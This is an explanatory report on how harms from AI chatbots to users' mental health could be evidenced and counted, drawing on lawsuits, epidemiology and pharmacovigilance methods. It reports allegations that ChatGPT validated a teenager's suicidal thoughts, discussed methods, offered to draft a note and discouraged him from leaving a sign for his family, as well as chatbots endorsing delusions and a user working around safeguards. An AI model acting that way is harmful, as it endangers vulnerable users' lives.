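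The therapy app trial gives better evidence, and its result is more modest. Depression scores fell by 2.7 points with both the app and the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, but the difference was not significant. People used the app nearly four times as long as the workbook but didn't get better any faster. Everyone in the trial got one or the other, so it can't show how much either helped compared with nothing. It also measured symptoms rather than suicides. Detecting a small reduction in suicides would take a trial about as large as detecting an equally small increase.

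Benefits and harms of plausible size could coexist without anyone noticing either. Suppose ChatGPT prevents 3% of the 106,800 suicides expected among its users in a year and causes additional suicides equal to 2% of that number. Total deaths would fall by about 1,070, so national statistics would show, if anything, a slight improvement, even though about 2,140 people had died who would otherwise have lived. If OpenAI could prevent those deaths without losing the benefit to others, the net number of lives saved would triple to about 3,200.

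## What are lawsuits evidence of?

Even a perfect count of excess deaths would not show whether a chatbot caused one particular death. Bereaved families ask courts to decide that, and a court must decide with whatever evidence exists. Lawsuits can also bring out records that researchers can't get, such as a company's internal emails. But most of what the public hears about a case comes from the complaint, which contains only the plaintiff's claims.

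### Where the cases stand

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user, brought what her lawyers describe as the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also named Google and Character.AI's two founders. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents families, says she also kept Google and the founders in the case. Character.AI settled in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether its chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

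Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases before a single judge. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, and the order paused their case along with the others until a coordinating judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that there were 33 on 1 December. None appears to have reached a jury, and the litigation could last for years.

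States have also begun to sue. Florida was first, filing the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to make Sam Altman personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

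### What each stage adds

| Stage | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | One side's detailed account | Whether the account is true and complete |
| Chat logs | The exact words and their order | What happened away from the screen |
| Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial | Internal documents, usage data, testimony under oath | Whether a fault in the company's conduct affected this person |
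| Expert testimony | An opinion on cause that the other side can challenge | What experts whom neither side pays would conclude |
| Verdict | A decision about this case | How often the product harms people |
| Settlement | An end to the dispute, usually with a payment | Everything about cause |

A court can let a suit go ahead without having examined any evidence. When a company asks a California judge to throw out a complaint, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), a judge accepted on this basis that Uber's app was a "product", leaving until later the question of whether the plaintiffs could prove it. The ruling in *Garcia* came at the same early stage, so it is evidence about what the law allows families to claim, not about what Character.AI did to Setzer.

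Some public databases do not clearly separate allegations from established facts. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry labelled "AI generated" in a monitor of AI incidents, bases its classification of the seven November suits on the claim that ChatGPT's use is "directly linked" to multiple suicides. At that point the plaintiffs had only alleged the link. The AI Incident Database uses "allegedly" in its entry on Adam Raine, but the reports filed there include OpenAI's own statement about the litigation. A researcher who counted that database's reports as separate pieces of evidence would therefore include the defendant's statement as well as the accusation.

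Complaints also resemble one another because lawyers reuse text, whatever happened to the people in them. The request to coordinate the first eight cases, attached to the court's order, describes ChatGPT's features in the same words as the Raine family's complaint, including its "24/7 availability capable of supplanting human relationships". Eight doctors independently describing the same unusual reaction would be strong evidence of a pattern, but the eight state suits share lawyers and large identical passages, so their descriptions are closer to one account repeated than to eight separate ones.

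Even a verdict can be misleading evidence. In 1994 a Kentucky jury cleared Eli Lilly in a suit over Prozac brought by survivors of a workplace shooting and relatives of the victims. The judge came to suspect that the two sides had secretly made a deal before the jury decided, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had therefore held back evidence they had fought to use. He was right about the deal, and in 1997 the court changed its record to show that the parties had settled. For more than two years, people could cite the verdict as a jury's considered judgment on Prozac without knowing that the plaintiffs had stopped trying to win.

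### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raine case has produced the fullest public exchange between a family and a chatbot company. The family's account comes from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, and OpenAI's comes from its answer of November 2025. Neither account has been tested at trial.

| Issue | What the family alleges | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's earlier state | He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided his distress | He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it |
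| ChatGPT's replies | It validated his darkest thoughts, discussed methods and offered to draft a suicide note | It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
| Other people | It drew him away from his family | He told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people, who ignored him |
| Rules and safeguards | OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide to keep users engaged | He broke the terms of use and worked around the safeguards |
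| Cause of death | The predictable result of design choices | "not caused by ChatGPT" |

Insurance Journal (2025) carried most of OpenAI's answer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* describes the argument about terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Most of these statements could be true together. A boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts could have received 100 referrals to help and also replies that made his death more likely. His history weakens the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, because it raises the chance that he would have died anyway. But it may help the family show that OpenAI was at fault. If Adam told ChatGPT about years of suicidal thoughts, there was more reason for ChatGPT to treat him as a user in danger.

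Both sides rely on the chat log for facts that it can't establish. The log can show that Adam wrote that people had ignored his cries for help, but not whether they had, since a suicidal teenager may misread his family or miss their efforts. A lawsuit can add sworn testimony about this from his relatives, friends and teachers.

The family's lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's mentions may be in messages that OpenAI counts as referrals to help, because a reply that gives the full name of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline also mentions suicide. OpenAI's count of referrals is just as incomplete, because it leaves out messages that got none. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If all of them were Adam's, and 100 referrals each answered a different one, 277 flagged messages got no referral.

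The lawyers also argue that the company could have known, because OpenAI's detector can identify self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". Accuracy is a poor measure for something this rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or planning, so a program that never flagged anything would be correct for about 99.95% of messages. The complaint also contains better evidence about the detector. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but a photograph that Adam sent shortly before his death scored 0% for risk. If those figures are right, the software detected a worsening pattern over months but missed the most urgent message.

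The family also links the harm to a change in OpenAI's rules. They allege that on 12 February 2025 the company stopped listing suicide and self-harm as "disallowed content" and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits their claim, but people may also use a chatbot more because they are getting worse. OpenAI has the data to separate these explanations. If the new rule drew suicidal users into longer conversations, use should have jumped in many other accounts in February 2025, whereas Adam's own decline would have increased only his use.

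One passage in the log suggests that ChatGPT removed a chance for Adam's family to step in. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. This is a narrower claim about cause than saying the chatbot made him suicidal, and a jury could judge how likely his family was to have noticed.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Reading more of the transcripts would be the best way to settle whether the quotations are representative, and the family's choice suggests that they don't expect the full transcripts to embarrass them.

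### Can it happen, and did it happen here?

In a case about a drug or a chemical, American courts usually require the plaintiff to prove both general and specific causation. Both sides hire experts, and a judge decides which of them the jury may hear.

The leading case on screening expert witnesses, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), concerned Debendox (sold in America as Bendectin), the morning-sickness drug that William McBride wrongly blamed for birth defects. The US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable. They may ask whether the theory is testable, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether they accept it. California has its own rules, under which judges exclude speculative opinions.

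The same event can lead to suits in both state and federal court. The 56-year-old man in *The Wall Street Journal*'s report killed his mother and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one law firm sued in state court for the mother's estate, and about three weeks later another sued in federal court for the son's. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the second suit. One court could therefore allow testimony from an expert on delusions whom the other excludes.

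General causation may be the harder step in the psychosis cases. In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers state that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" and cite published articles for the surrounding claims. A judge is likely to ask what those articles found, since most of the work on AI-associated psychosis that Diel and colleagues reviewed was theoretical. Experts could add the published cases and the controlled tests of chatbots' replies, but those tests did not measure illness in users. Judges don't always require population studies, particularly where nobody has been able to do them, so the outcome is hard to predict.

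It is easier to show that words can contribute to a suicide. A person in despair can respond to encouragement to die, and believing this doesn't require a study of chatbot users. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite California's law against helping someone to die by suicide. Courts have traditionally asked whether a suicide was an independent act that breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. That rule has exceptions, and the families will argue that their cases qualify because of ChatGPT's part in the conversations.

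To assess specific causation, an expert commonly lists the possible causes of a patient's illness and tries to rule them out one by one. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Bipolar disorder causes mania without any chatbot, so his expert will have to explain why this episode would have been milder, or would not have happened, if ChatGPT had replied differently.

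The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, looks simpler. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and write that police found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The lack of a known cause is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it may seem, because many families find no explanation for a suicide even when no chatbot was involved. In a 2018 analysis of deaths in 27 US states, CDC found that 54% of people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition.

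A claim can succeed even if the injured person was already ill. In California a cause need only be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it can be one of several. Nor does a defendant escape liability merely because a less vulnerable person would not have been harmed. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts will help it most if a jury concludes from it that he would have died anyway.

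OpenAI also told the court that Adam's failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress at least partly caused the harm, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. California juries can divide fault among several parties. If a jury assigned 60% of the fault to OpenAI, journalists might report that ChatGPT was 60% responsible for the death. That figure would be a judgment about blame, and wouldn't mean that Adam's risk had risen by 60% or that there was a 60% chance he would otherwise have lived.

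### Must the risk double?

Civil courts in the United States decide most questions by asking whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. Some judges have turned this into a rule about relative risk. When the Bendectin case returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of the defects.

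The reasoning is simple. If users have a relative risk of *RR*, the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the product is

(*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*.

At a relative risk of 2, the product caused half of the cases among its users. If nothing else distinguishes one user's case from another's, the product probably caused a given case only when the relative risk is above 2.

| Example | Relative risk | Excess share of users' cases |
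|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the imaginary country | 1.3 | 23% |
| Vioxx, in the trial that led to its withdrawal | 1.92 | 48% |
| Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the young | 1.95 | 49% |
| A tripled risk | 3 | 67% |

The FDA acted on the antidepressant figure, and Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks and strokes, after the trial. Yet a judge who applied the rule strictly to either number would rule against every patient. The rule gives a yes-or-no answer, and the evidence is the same for all 260 admitted users in the imaginary country, so all of them would lose in court, although the chatbot had added 60 admissions. If the relative risk were 2.1, all the admitted users could win, although 48% would have fallen ill anyway.

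The rule also treats an estimate as exact. The confidence interval for antidepressants ran from 1.28 to 2.98, so the excess share could be from 22% to 66%.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the excess share is not the probability that a product caused a person's illness. Suppose the chatbot added 60 admissions and also made 100 of the 200 that would have happened anyway occur in spring instead of autumn. The yearly totals would be the same, so the relative risk would still be 1.3, but the chatbot would have played a part in 160 of the 260 admissions, or 62%. The excess share is also too low if the chatbot prevented some admissions. If it caused 100 and prevented 40, it caused 38% of the users' admissions, not 23%.

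An average relative risk can also be wrong for the person in court. Suppose 100,000 of the million users talked to the chatbot for hours every night and had four times the usual risk, while it had no effect on the other 900,000. There would be 80 admissions among the heavy users and 180 among the rest, again a total of 260 and a relative risk of 1.3. A heavy user's admission would have a 75% chance of being an excess case, and anyone else's would have no chance. A figure for all of ChatGPT's users would therefore be a poor guide to the risk for someone who used it as heavily as Adam Raine.

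The formula can also overstate the harm if the groups being compared differ in other ways. If vulnerable people are drawn to heavy use, a harmless chatbot could appear to triple the risk, and the formula would wrongly attribute two-thirds of the heavy users' cases to it.

Not every court treats a relative risk of 2 as a strict limit. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a California appeal court allowed an expert to combine studies showing more than a doubled risk of bladder cancer with the patient's own history, without ruling out every other conceivable cause. For chatbots, the dispute is still hypothetical because nobody has measured the relative risk, so neither the families nor OpenAI can show whether it is above or below 2.

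### Winning without a rate

Many claims against chatbot companies don't depend on how often the product harms people. A factory worker who loses a finger because a saw has no guard can win a case without knowing how many other workers have been hurt. The worker has to show that the saw was badly designed and that a guard would have prevented the injury.

In California, a plaintiff can prove that a product's design is defective by showing that it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the jury can weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, to explain how plaintiffs apply such theories to AI. His family alleges that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused his mental illness and suicide.

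The Raine family's lawyers argue that a safer design already existed. ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text, so they reason that OpenAI could have made it refuse to continue certain conversations about suicide. They also cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single messages but 73.5% when tested with conversations. These facts are relevant to the design regardless of how many people have died.

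In such a case the court compares ChatGPT with a safer version of it, so a jury could find that a better design would have saved Adam Raine even if ChatGPT prevents more suicides than it causes. A study that found a net benefit would not contradict an award to the family, or show by itself that the design was sound.

Rates still matter somewhat, because a jury weighs risks against benefits partly by considering how likely the danger was. OpenAI could present its tiny percentages and point out that a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide might abandon people who have nobody else to talk to. But once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company that never measured how often its product harms people might struggle to prove that.

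A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or could have known, and on whether a warning would have changed what happened. A handful of cases can matter a great deal to such a claim. Six patients could alert Lilly to a possible danger from Prozac, even though they couldn't establish how often the drug made people suicidal. Mathias Habib's father told The San Francisco Focal that his son would have avoided ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk. He could be wrong about what his son would have done, but no population figure would settle that.

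The states need a rate even less, because their main claim is deception. Much of the argument will therefore be about what OpenAI told parents and what it knew at the time.

All of these claims face OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to products. If the company wins that argument, families will have to rely more on negligence and could lose their strongest claims without a court finding that ChatGPT is safe.

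### What regulators can learn from them

Lawsuits have sometimes revealed drug risks that regulators had missed. In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), Aaron Kesselheim and Jerry Avorn describe how lawsuits uncovered unpublished data and company decisions. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from the Vioxx litigation to examine Merck's trials of the drug in patients with dementia. The documents showed that Merck's internal analyses had found significantly more deaths among patients taking Vioxx, which doctors could not have learned from the published papers.

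Chatbot companies may hold equally important data, and courts can make them hand it over. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). If one conversation in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 such conversations. In April 2026 another judge gave OpenAI only days to give a woman's lawyers the logs of a user she said was stalking her, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

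Such access comes with conditions that limit its value to everyone else. OpenAI's privacy objection did not persuade the judge in the copyright case, partly because a protective order restricts what the newspapers can do with the logs. A psychiatrist or health agency could not get them just by asking. Anonymous logs also can't be matched to hospital records, so even 20 million would not show who became ill. And if the parties settle before trial, the most revealing documents may never become public. When Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx claims without admitting fault, many of its documents had already come out at earlier trials, whereas *Garcia* ended without a trial.

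Lawyers also choose their cases, so lawsuits are a poor sample of the people harmed. Five of the first eight cases in the San Francisco litigation (63%) concerned deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Deaths made up 2% of the accounts that the Human Line Project collected. A law firm must pay for experts and years of work, so it has good reason to prefer a case about a death with a complete chat log to one about a month of delusions followed by recovery. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California before they added four in October, so their choices could account for nearly half of the 33.

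Test trials narrow the sample further. Thousands of suits have been filed over social media and children's mental health, but Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* describes lawyers arguing over what would be only the second and third trials in Los Angeles. Meta's lawyer called those two cases "fundamentally different". Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026. These verdicts will encourage families who are suing chatbot companies, but they are not evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

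Lawsuits can also distort other data. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis, 2013) examined reports to the FDA about an acne drug that lawyers had linked to bowel disease in widely advertised lawsuits. Lawyers submitted 1,944 of the 2,214 reports of the disease between 2003 and 2011, or 88%, compared with under 4% of reports about all drugs. Later studies that compared users with non-users found little or no added risk, although the report totals alone would have looked like an alarming cluster.

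A report from a lawyer can still be true, and an advertisement may reach someone with a real injury who would never have contacted a regulator. Courts can also expose weak claims. In 2005 a federal judge in Texas examined a large group of lawsuits over silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. She found that just 12 doctors had diagnosed more than 9,000 plaintiffs, and concluded that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money". She could discover this only because the defendants could question the doctors under oath, which nobody can do with a person who fills in an anonymous form on a website.

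The number of suits is therefore among the least useful things about them for a regulator. It rose from 12 to 33 between February and December 2026, but this is weak evidence that harm increased, because coordination makes each new suit cheaper to bring, publicity brings in new clients, and some of the events happened long before anyone sued. The small total doesn't show that harm is rare either, since there would be only about 33 suits if ChatGPT had contributed to 1,000 deaths and one family in 30 had sued.

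## How could harms be counted systematically?

Lawyers take the cases they think they can win, so a list of lawsuits can't show how many people a chatbot has harmed. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects, because doctors and patients report only some of them. Regulators make reports easy to send and look for patterns in them. When a pattern worries them, they study the suspected harm in a group of known size. Researchers could do the same for chatbots, but most of the reporting channels and data they would need don't exist yet.

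### Voluntary reports

The UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster. Doctors, pharmacists and patients use it to report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, without having to prove that the drug caused them. In the United States, patients and doctors can report to the FDA through MedWatch, and drug companies have to pass on reports that reach them. Staff at both agencies search the reports for signs that a drug may be causing harm.

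Yellow Card also accepts reports about software. The MHRA wants to hear of any event that injured someone, nearly did so, or affected their diagnosis or treatment. But people may not report errors they know about. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* says the regulator searched its database for incidents with AI scribes, programs that write up doctors' consultations, and had found none by about August 2025. Yet the chair of the Royal College of GPs said the college knew that scribes could invent details. A GP who commented on the article suggested that doctors treat the program's notes as a first draft and so don't report the mistakes they correct.

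Companies must report incidents with only some products. According to MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), manufacturers must report serious incidents with software that counts as a medical device, under rules that Great Britain tightened in June 2025. The report's examples of risk include therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. In both Britain and the United States, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression will usually qualify, but a general assistant usually won't, even if far more people talk to it about depression.

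A scheme limited to therapy apps would leave out most of the reported cases. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports that the Human Line Project had collected almost 450 stories by June 2026. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusions or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. The stories aren't a random sample, but even if the true share were several times higher, the scheme would still miss most cases of delusions or psychosis.

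Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, propose adapting Yellow Card to cover mental health harms from AI. They argue that clinicians see the patients but not the inside of the model, developers have the conversations but no clinical training, and regulators can force changes but have no signal to act on. They also want developers to give users and families an easy way to report a harmful conversation. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), an expert workshop for the World Health Organization took a similar view in 2026, recommending that governments and health systems respond to all generative AI, whether or not its makers intend it for mental health.

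### What counts as an adverse event?

Researchers need to agree on what a harmful event is before they can count them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built specifically for mental health. No study defined an adverse event, and only two formally monitored such events. In a trial of the therapy app Woebot, researchers recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message about being hungover, and no serious harms. In the other study, staff stepped in 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave inappropriate medical advice. Counting these corrections measures how often the chatbot made mistakes but can't show whether any patient got worse.

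Trials of older digital mental health treatments also often left adverse events out of their main publications. The MHRA's report cites a review in which only 26% of trials included them.

Harm is hard to define because good therapy can be painful. Someone who cries all evening after talking about a bereavement may be getting better. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, note that estimates of adverse events in therapy with human therapists range from 3% to over 50%, depending on how researchers define and measure them. They describe an existing scheme that distinguishes among any burdensome event during treatment, side effects of correct treatment, and harm caused by a therapist's errors. The same distinctions would help with chatbots. A user who breaks down after sensible replies and one who breaks down after the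 chatbot endorses a delusion have both had an adverse event, but only the second case points to a fault the developer could fix.

*Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint, defines such events broadly as any unintended negative outcome "temporally associated" with use of a digital system. This definition would let a doctor report an event without first deciding what caused it. The preprint proposes classifying events by the type of problem, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the system's features.

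Timing alone is weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to a breakdown, because anyone who uses one every week will have used it shortly before any breakdown. A workable definition of a chatbot-related harm would therefore need something more specific, such as a sharp rise in hours of use or a delusion that appears in the chats.

It may be best to keep two lists of harms. The first would contain hospital admissions, suicide attempts that reach a hospital, and deaths, which are fairly easy to recognise and so suit the calculation of rates. The second, broader list could include isolation, dependence and lost sleep, to help researchers notice unexpected harms. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with experience of the problem to agree on a working definition through a Delphi process, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds until its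 views converge. They also warn that people may reinterpret their own experiences after reading about "AI psychosis", so the label could change who reports harms and what they report.

Public databases of AI incidents count very different things as incidents. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* lists the Danish search of patients' notes as an "AI Incident". According to the entry's explanation, labelled "AI generated", chatbot use "directly led" to worsening mental health and even suicides, although the Danish researchers had judged only that harm was possible. Another OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Systematically Violate Mental Health Ethics, Study Finds* (2025), is about research from Brown University. AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page includes OpenAI's weekly usage estimates as an incident. The databases are useful for finding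 news stories, but adding up their entries doesn't measure harm, because a single entry may concern one death, 38 patients or hundreds of thousands of people whose messages contained a warning sign.

### What a useful report would contain

A doctor can do little with a vague report such as "ChatGPT made my son psychotic." The table lists what a report would need to include. It uses the example of Ms. A, the UCSF patient who believed that her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself.

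| Item | Entry for Ms. A's first illness | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Delusions; seven days in a psychiatric hospital | Separates a bad night from a serious illness |
| Timing | Admission within hours of a sleepless night with the chatbot | Shows whether heavy use came before the first symptoms |
| Product and version | ChatGPT, running GPT-4o | Different models reply very differently |
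| Amount of use | Heavy overnight use; exact hours from the log | Separates a few questions from all-night conversations |
| Earlier illness | Depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no psychosis or mania | Helps to tell a new illness from a relapse |
| Other possible causes | Lost sleep; the stimulant methylphenidate | Allows others to judge how strong the case is |
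| Chat log | Preserved, and her doctors read it | Gives the exact words and their order |
| Reporter | Her psychiatrists | Relatives, users, doctors and lawyers notice different things |

Many people who report a harm will not know which version of the model they used, because a company can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. Developers could solve this with a reporting button that attaches the version and the hours of use but leaves out the conversation. The person could then decide separately whether to share it.

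Logs also disappear when users delete them. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure logging could help investigators as a flight recorder does after a plane crash, but they caution that mental health conversations are extremely sensitive. As a compromise, the company could lock a copy of the log when someone files a report and release it only with the user's permission or to a coroner.

A regulator may also receive several reports about the same person, for example from a mother, a psychiatrist and a lawyer. Staff can merge these reports only if they include some identifying detail, such as a date of birth, or a code that stands for it. An entirely anonymous form protects privacy better but makes duplicates hard to find.

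Once staff can recognise duplicates, they can use them to estimate how many cases nobody reported. Suppose psychiatrists in a region report 100 cases and relatives report 80, and 20 people appear on both lists. The relatives have then reported 20% of the psychiatrists' cases. If they are equally likely to report any other case, their 80 reports are 20% of all cases, so there are 400 cases in total and 240 are unreported. Epidemiologists call this method *capture-recapture*. For chatbot cases, the estimate would probably be too low, because families that fill in a form are also likely to take the person to a doctor, which makes the overlap larger than chance would, and isolated people may appear on neither list. The estimate also includes every case that meets the definition, whether or not a chatbot caused it.

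### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators can search for signals of possible harm without knowing how many people use a product. *Disproportionality analysis* compares the mix of problems that people report for one product with the mix for others. In an invented register of 400 reports, for example, half concern chatbot A.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems | Total |
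|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 (*a*) | 140 (*b*) | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 20 (*c*) | 180 (*d*) | 200 |

The simplest measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

[*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)].

Delusions make up 30% of the reports about chatbot A and 10% of the reports about other chatbots, so the ratio is 3. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 4.8, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Drug-safety staff often investigate when the ratio is 2 or more and is based on at least three cases.

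A ratio of 3 doesn't mean that A's users are three times as likely to become delusional. If A has 100 million users and the others together have 10 million, there are 0.6 reports of delusions per million users of A and 2 per million users of the others. By that measure A looks safer, though the share of delusions that get reported could differ too.

The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to delusions. Suppose A's developer had fixed a fault that led to 100 of the 140 other reports. Delusions would then make up 60 of the remaining 100 reports about A, and the ratio would double to 6, even though no more users had become delusional.

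Publicity can raise or lower the ratio. If newspapers ran stories about people who became delusional while using chatbot A, and 100 more of its users reported delusions, delusions would make up 160 of 300 reports about A and the ratio would rise to 5.3. If the stories were about chatbots in general and tripled the reports of delusions for every product, delusions would make up 180 of 320 reports about A and 60 of 240 about the others, and the ratio would fall to 2.25.

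Staff can partly correct for this by repeating the calculation with only the reports that arrived before the publicity, and by analysing reports from lawyers separately. The date of the illness is less helpful than the date of the report, because a newspaper story can prompt people to report something that happened a year earlier.

A register that covered only chatbots would also make it hard to detect a harm that all of them caused equally often. If every chatbot caused delusions at the same rate, delusions would make up about the same share of reports for each, and the ratio would be close to 1. Drug databases are less prone to this problem because they include thousands of unrelated medicines. A chatbot register could reduce it in the same way by accepting reports about social media, games and other software.

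### Asking everyone the same questions

None of these calculations gives a rate of harm. To estimate one, researchers need either data on everyone at risk or a fair comparison group. Several study designs could provide one or the other, and they differ in whose data they use and what they reveal about people's private lives.

| Design | What it estimates | Who holds the data | Privacy protection |
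|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in emergency departments | Share of patients in crisis who had used a chatbot heavily | Hospitals | Separate consent before anyone reads a chat |
| Questions in coroners' inquiries | Share of suicides that followed relevant conversations | Coroners, families and companies | Sealed logs; published totals only |
| Screening of health records | Share of patients whose notes describe harm | Health services | No names; analysis on the health service's own computers |
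| Case-control study | How much more common heavy use is among patients than among similar people | Researchers | Consent from both groups; hours of use instead of text |
| Same-person comparison | Change in risk during weeks of heavy use | Companies and hospitals | Daily totals instead of text |
| Linkage of logs to health records | Rates of illness at each level and kind of use | Companies and health services | Consent; codes instead of names; a secure system for analysis |
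| Staggered release | Effect of a change to the product | Companies and health services | Regional totals; no very small counts |

The easiest way to start is for clinicians to ask every patient about chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues propose taking a "technological history", similar to the questions doctors ask about alcohol. It would cover which chatbots a patient uses, for how long and at what time of night, whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is conscious, whether it has influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. JMIR's *What SoDP's Learning Collaborative Revealed* reports that about a third of clinicians have patients who use AI for mental health support, but that clinicians have no protocol for recognising harm.

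Forms that record patients' chatbot use need separate boxes for "no" and "not asked". Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with a first episode of psychosis, doctors ask 400 of them about chatbots, and 80 say they use one heavily. That is 20% of those asked, but a researcher who counted the other 600 as "no" would get 8%. Even the 20% may be too high if doctors ask mainly when they suspect a chatbot played a role, or too low if patients are ashamed to admit heavy use. Hospitals should also put the same questions to patients without psychosis, such as people with broken wrists, because 20% of them may be heavy users too.

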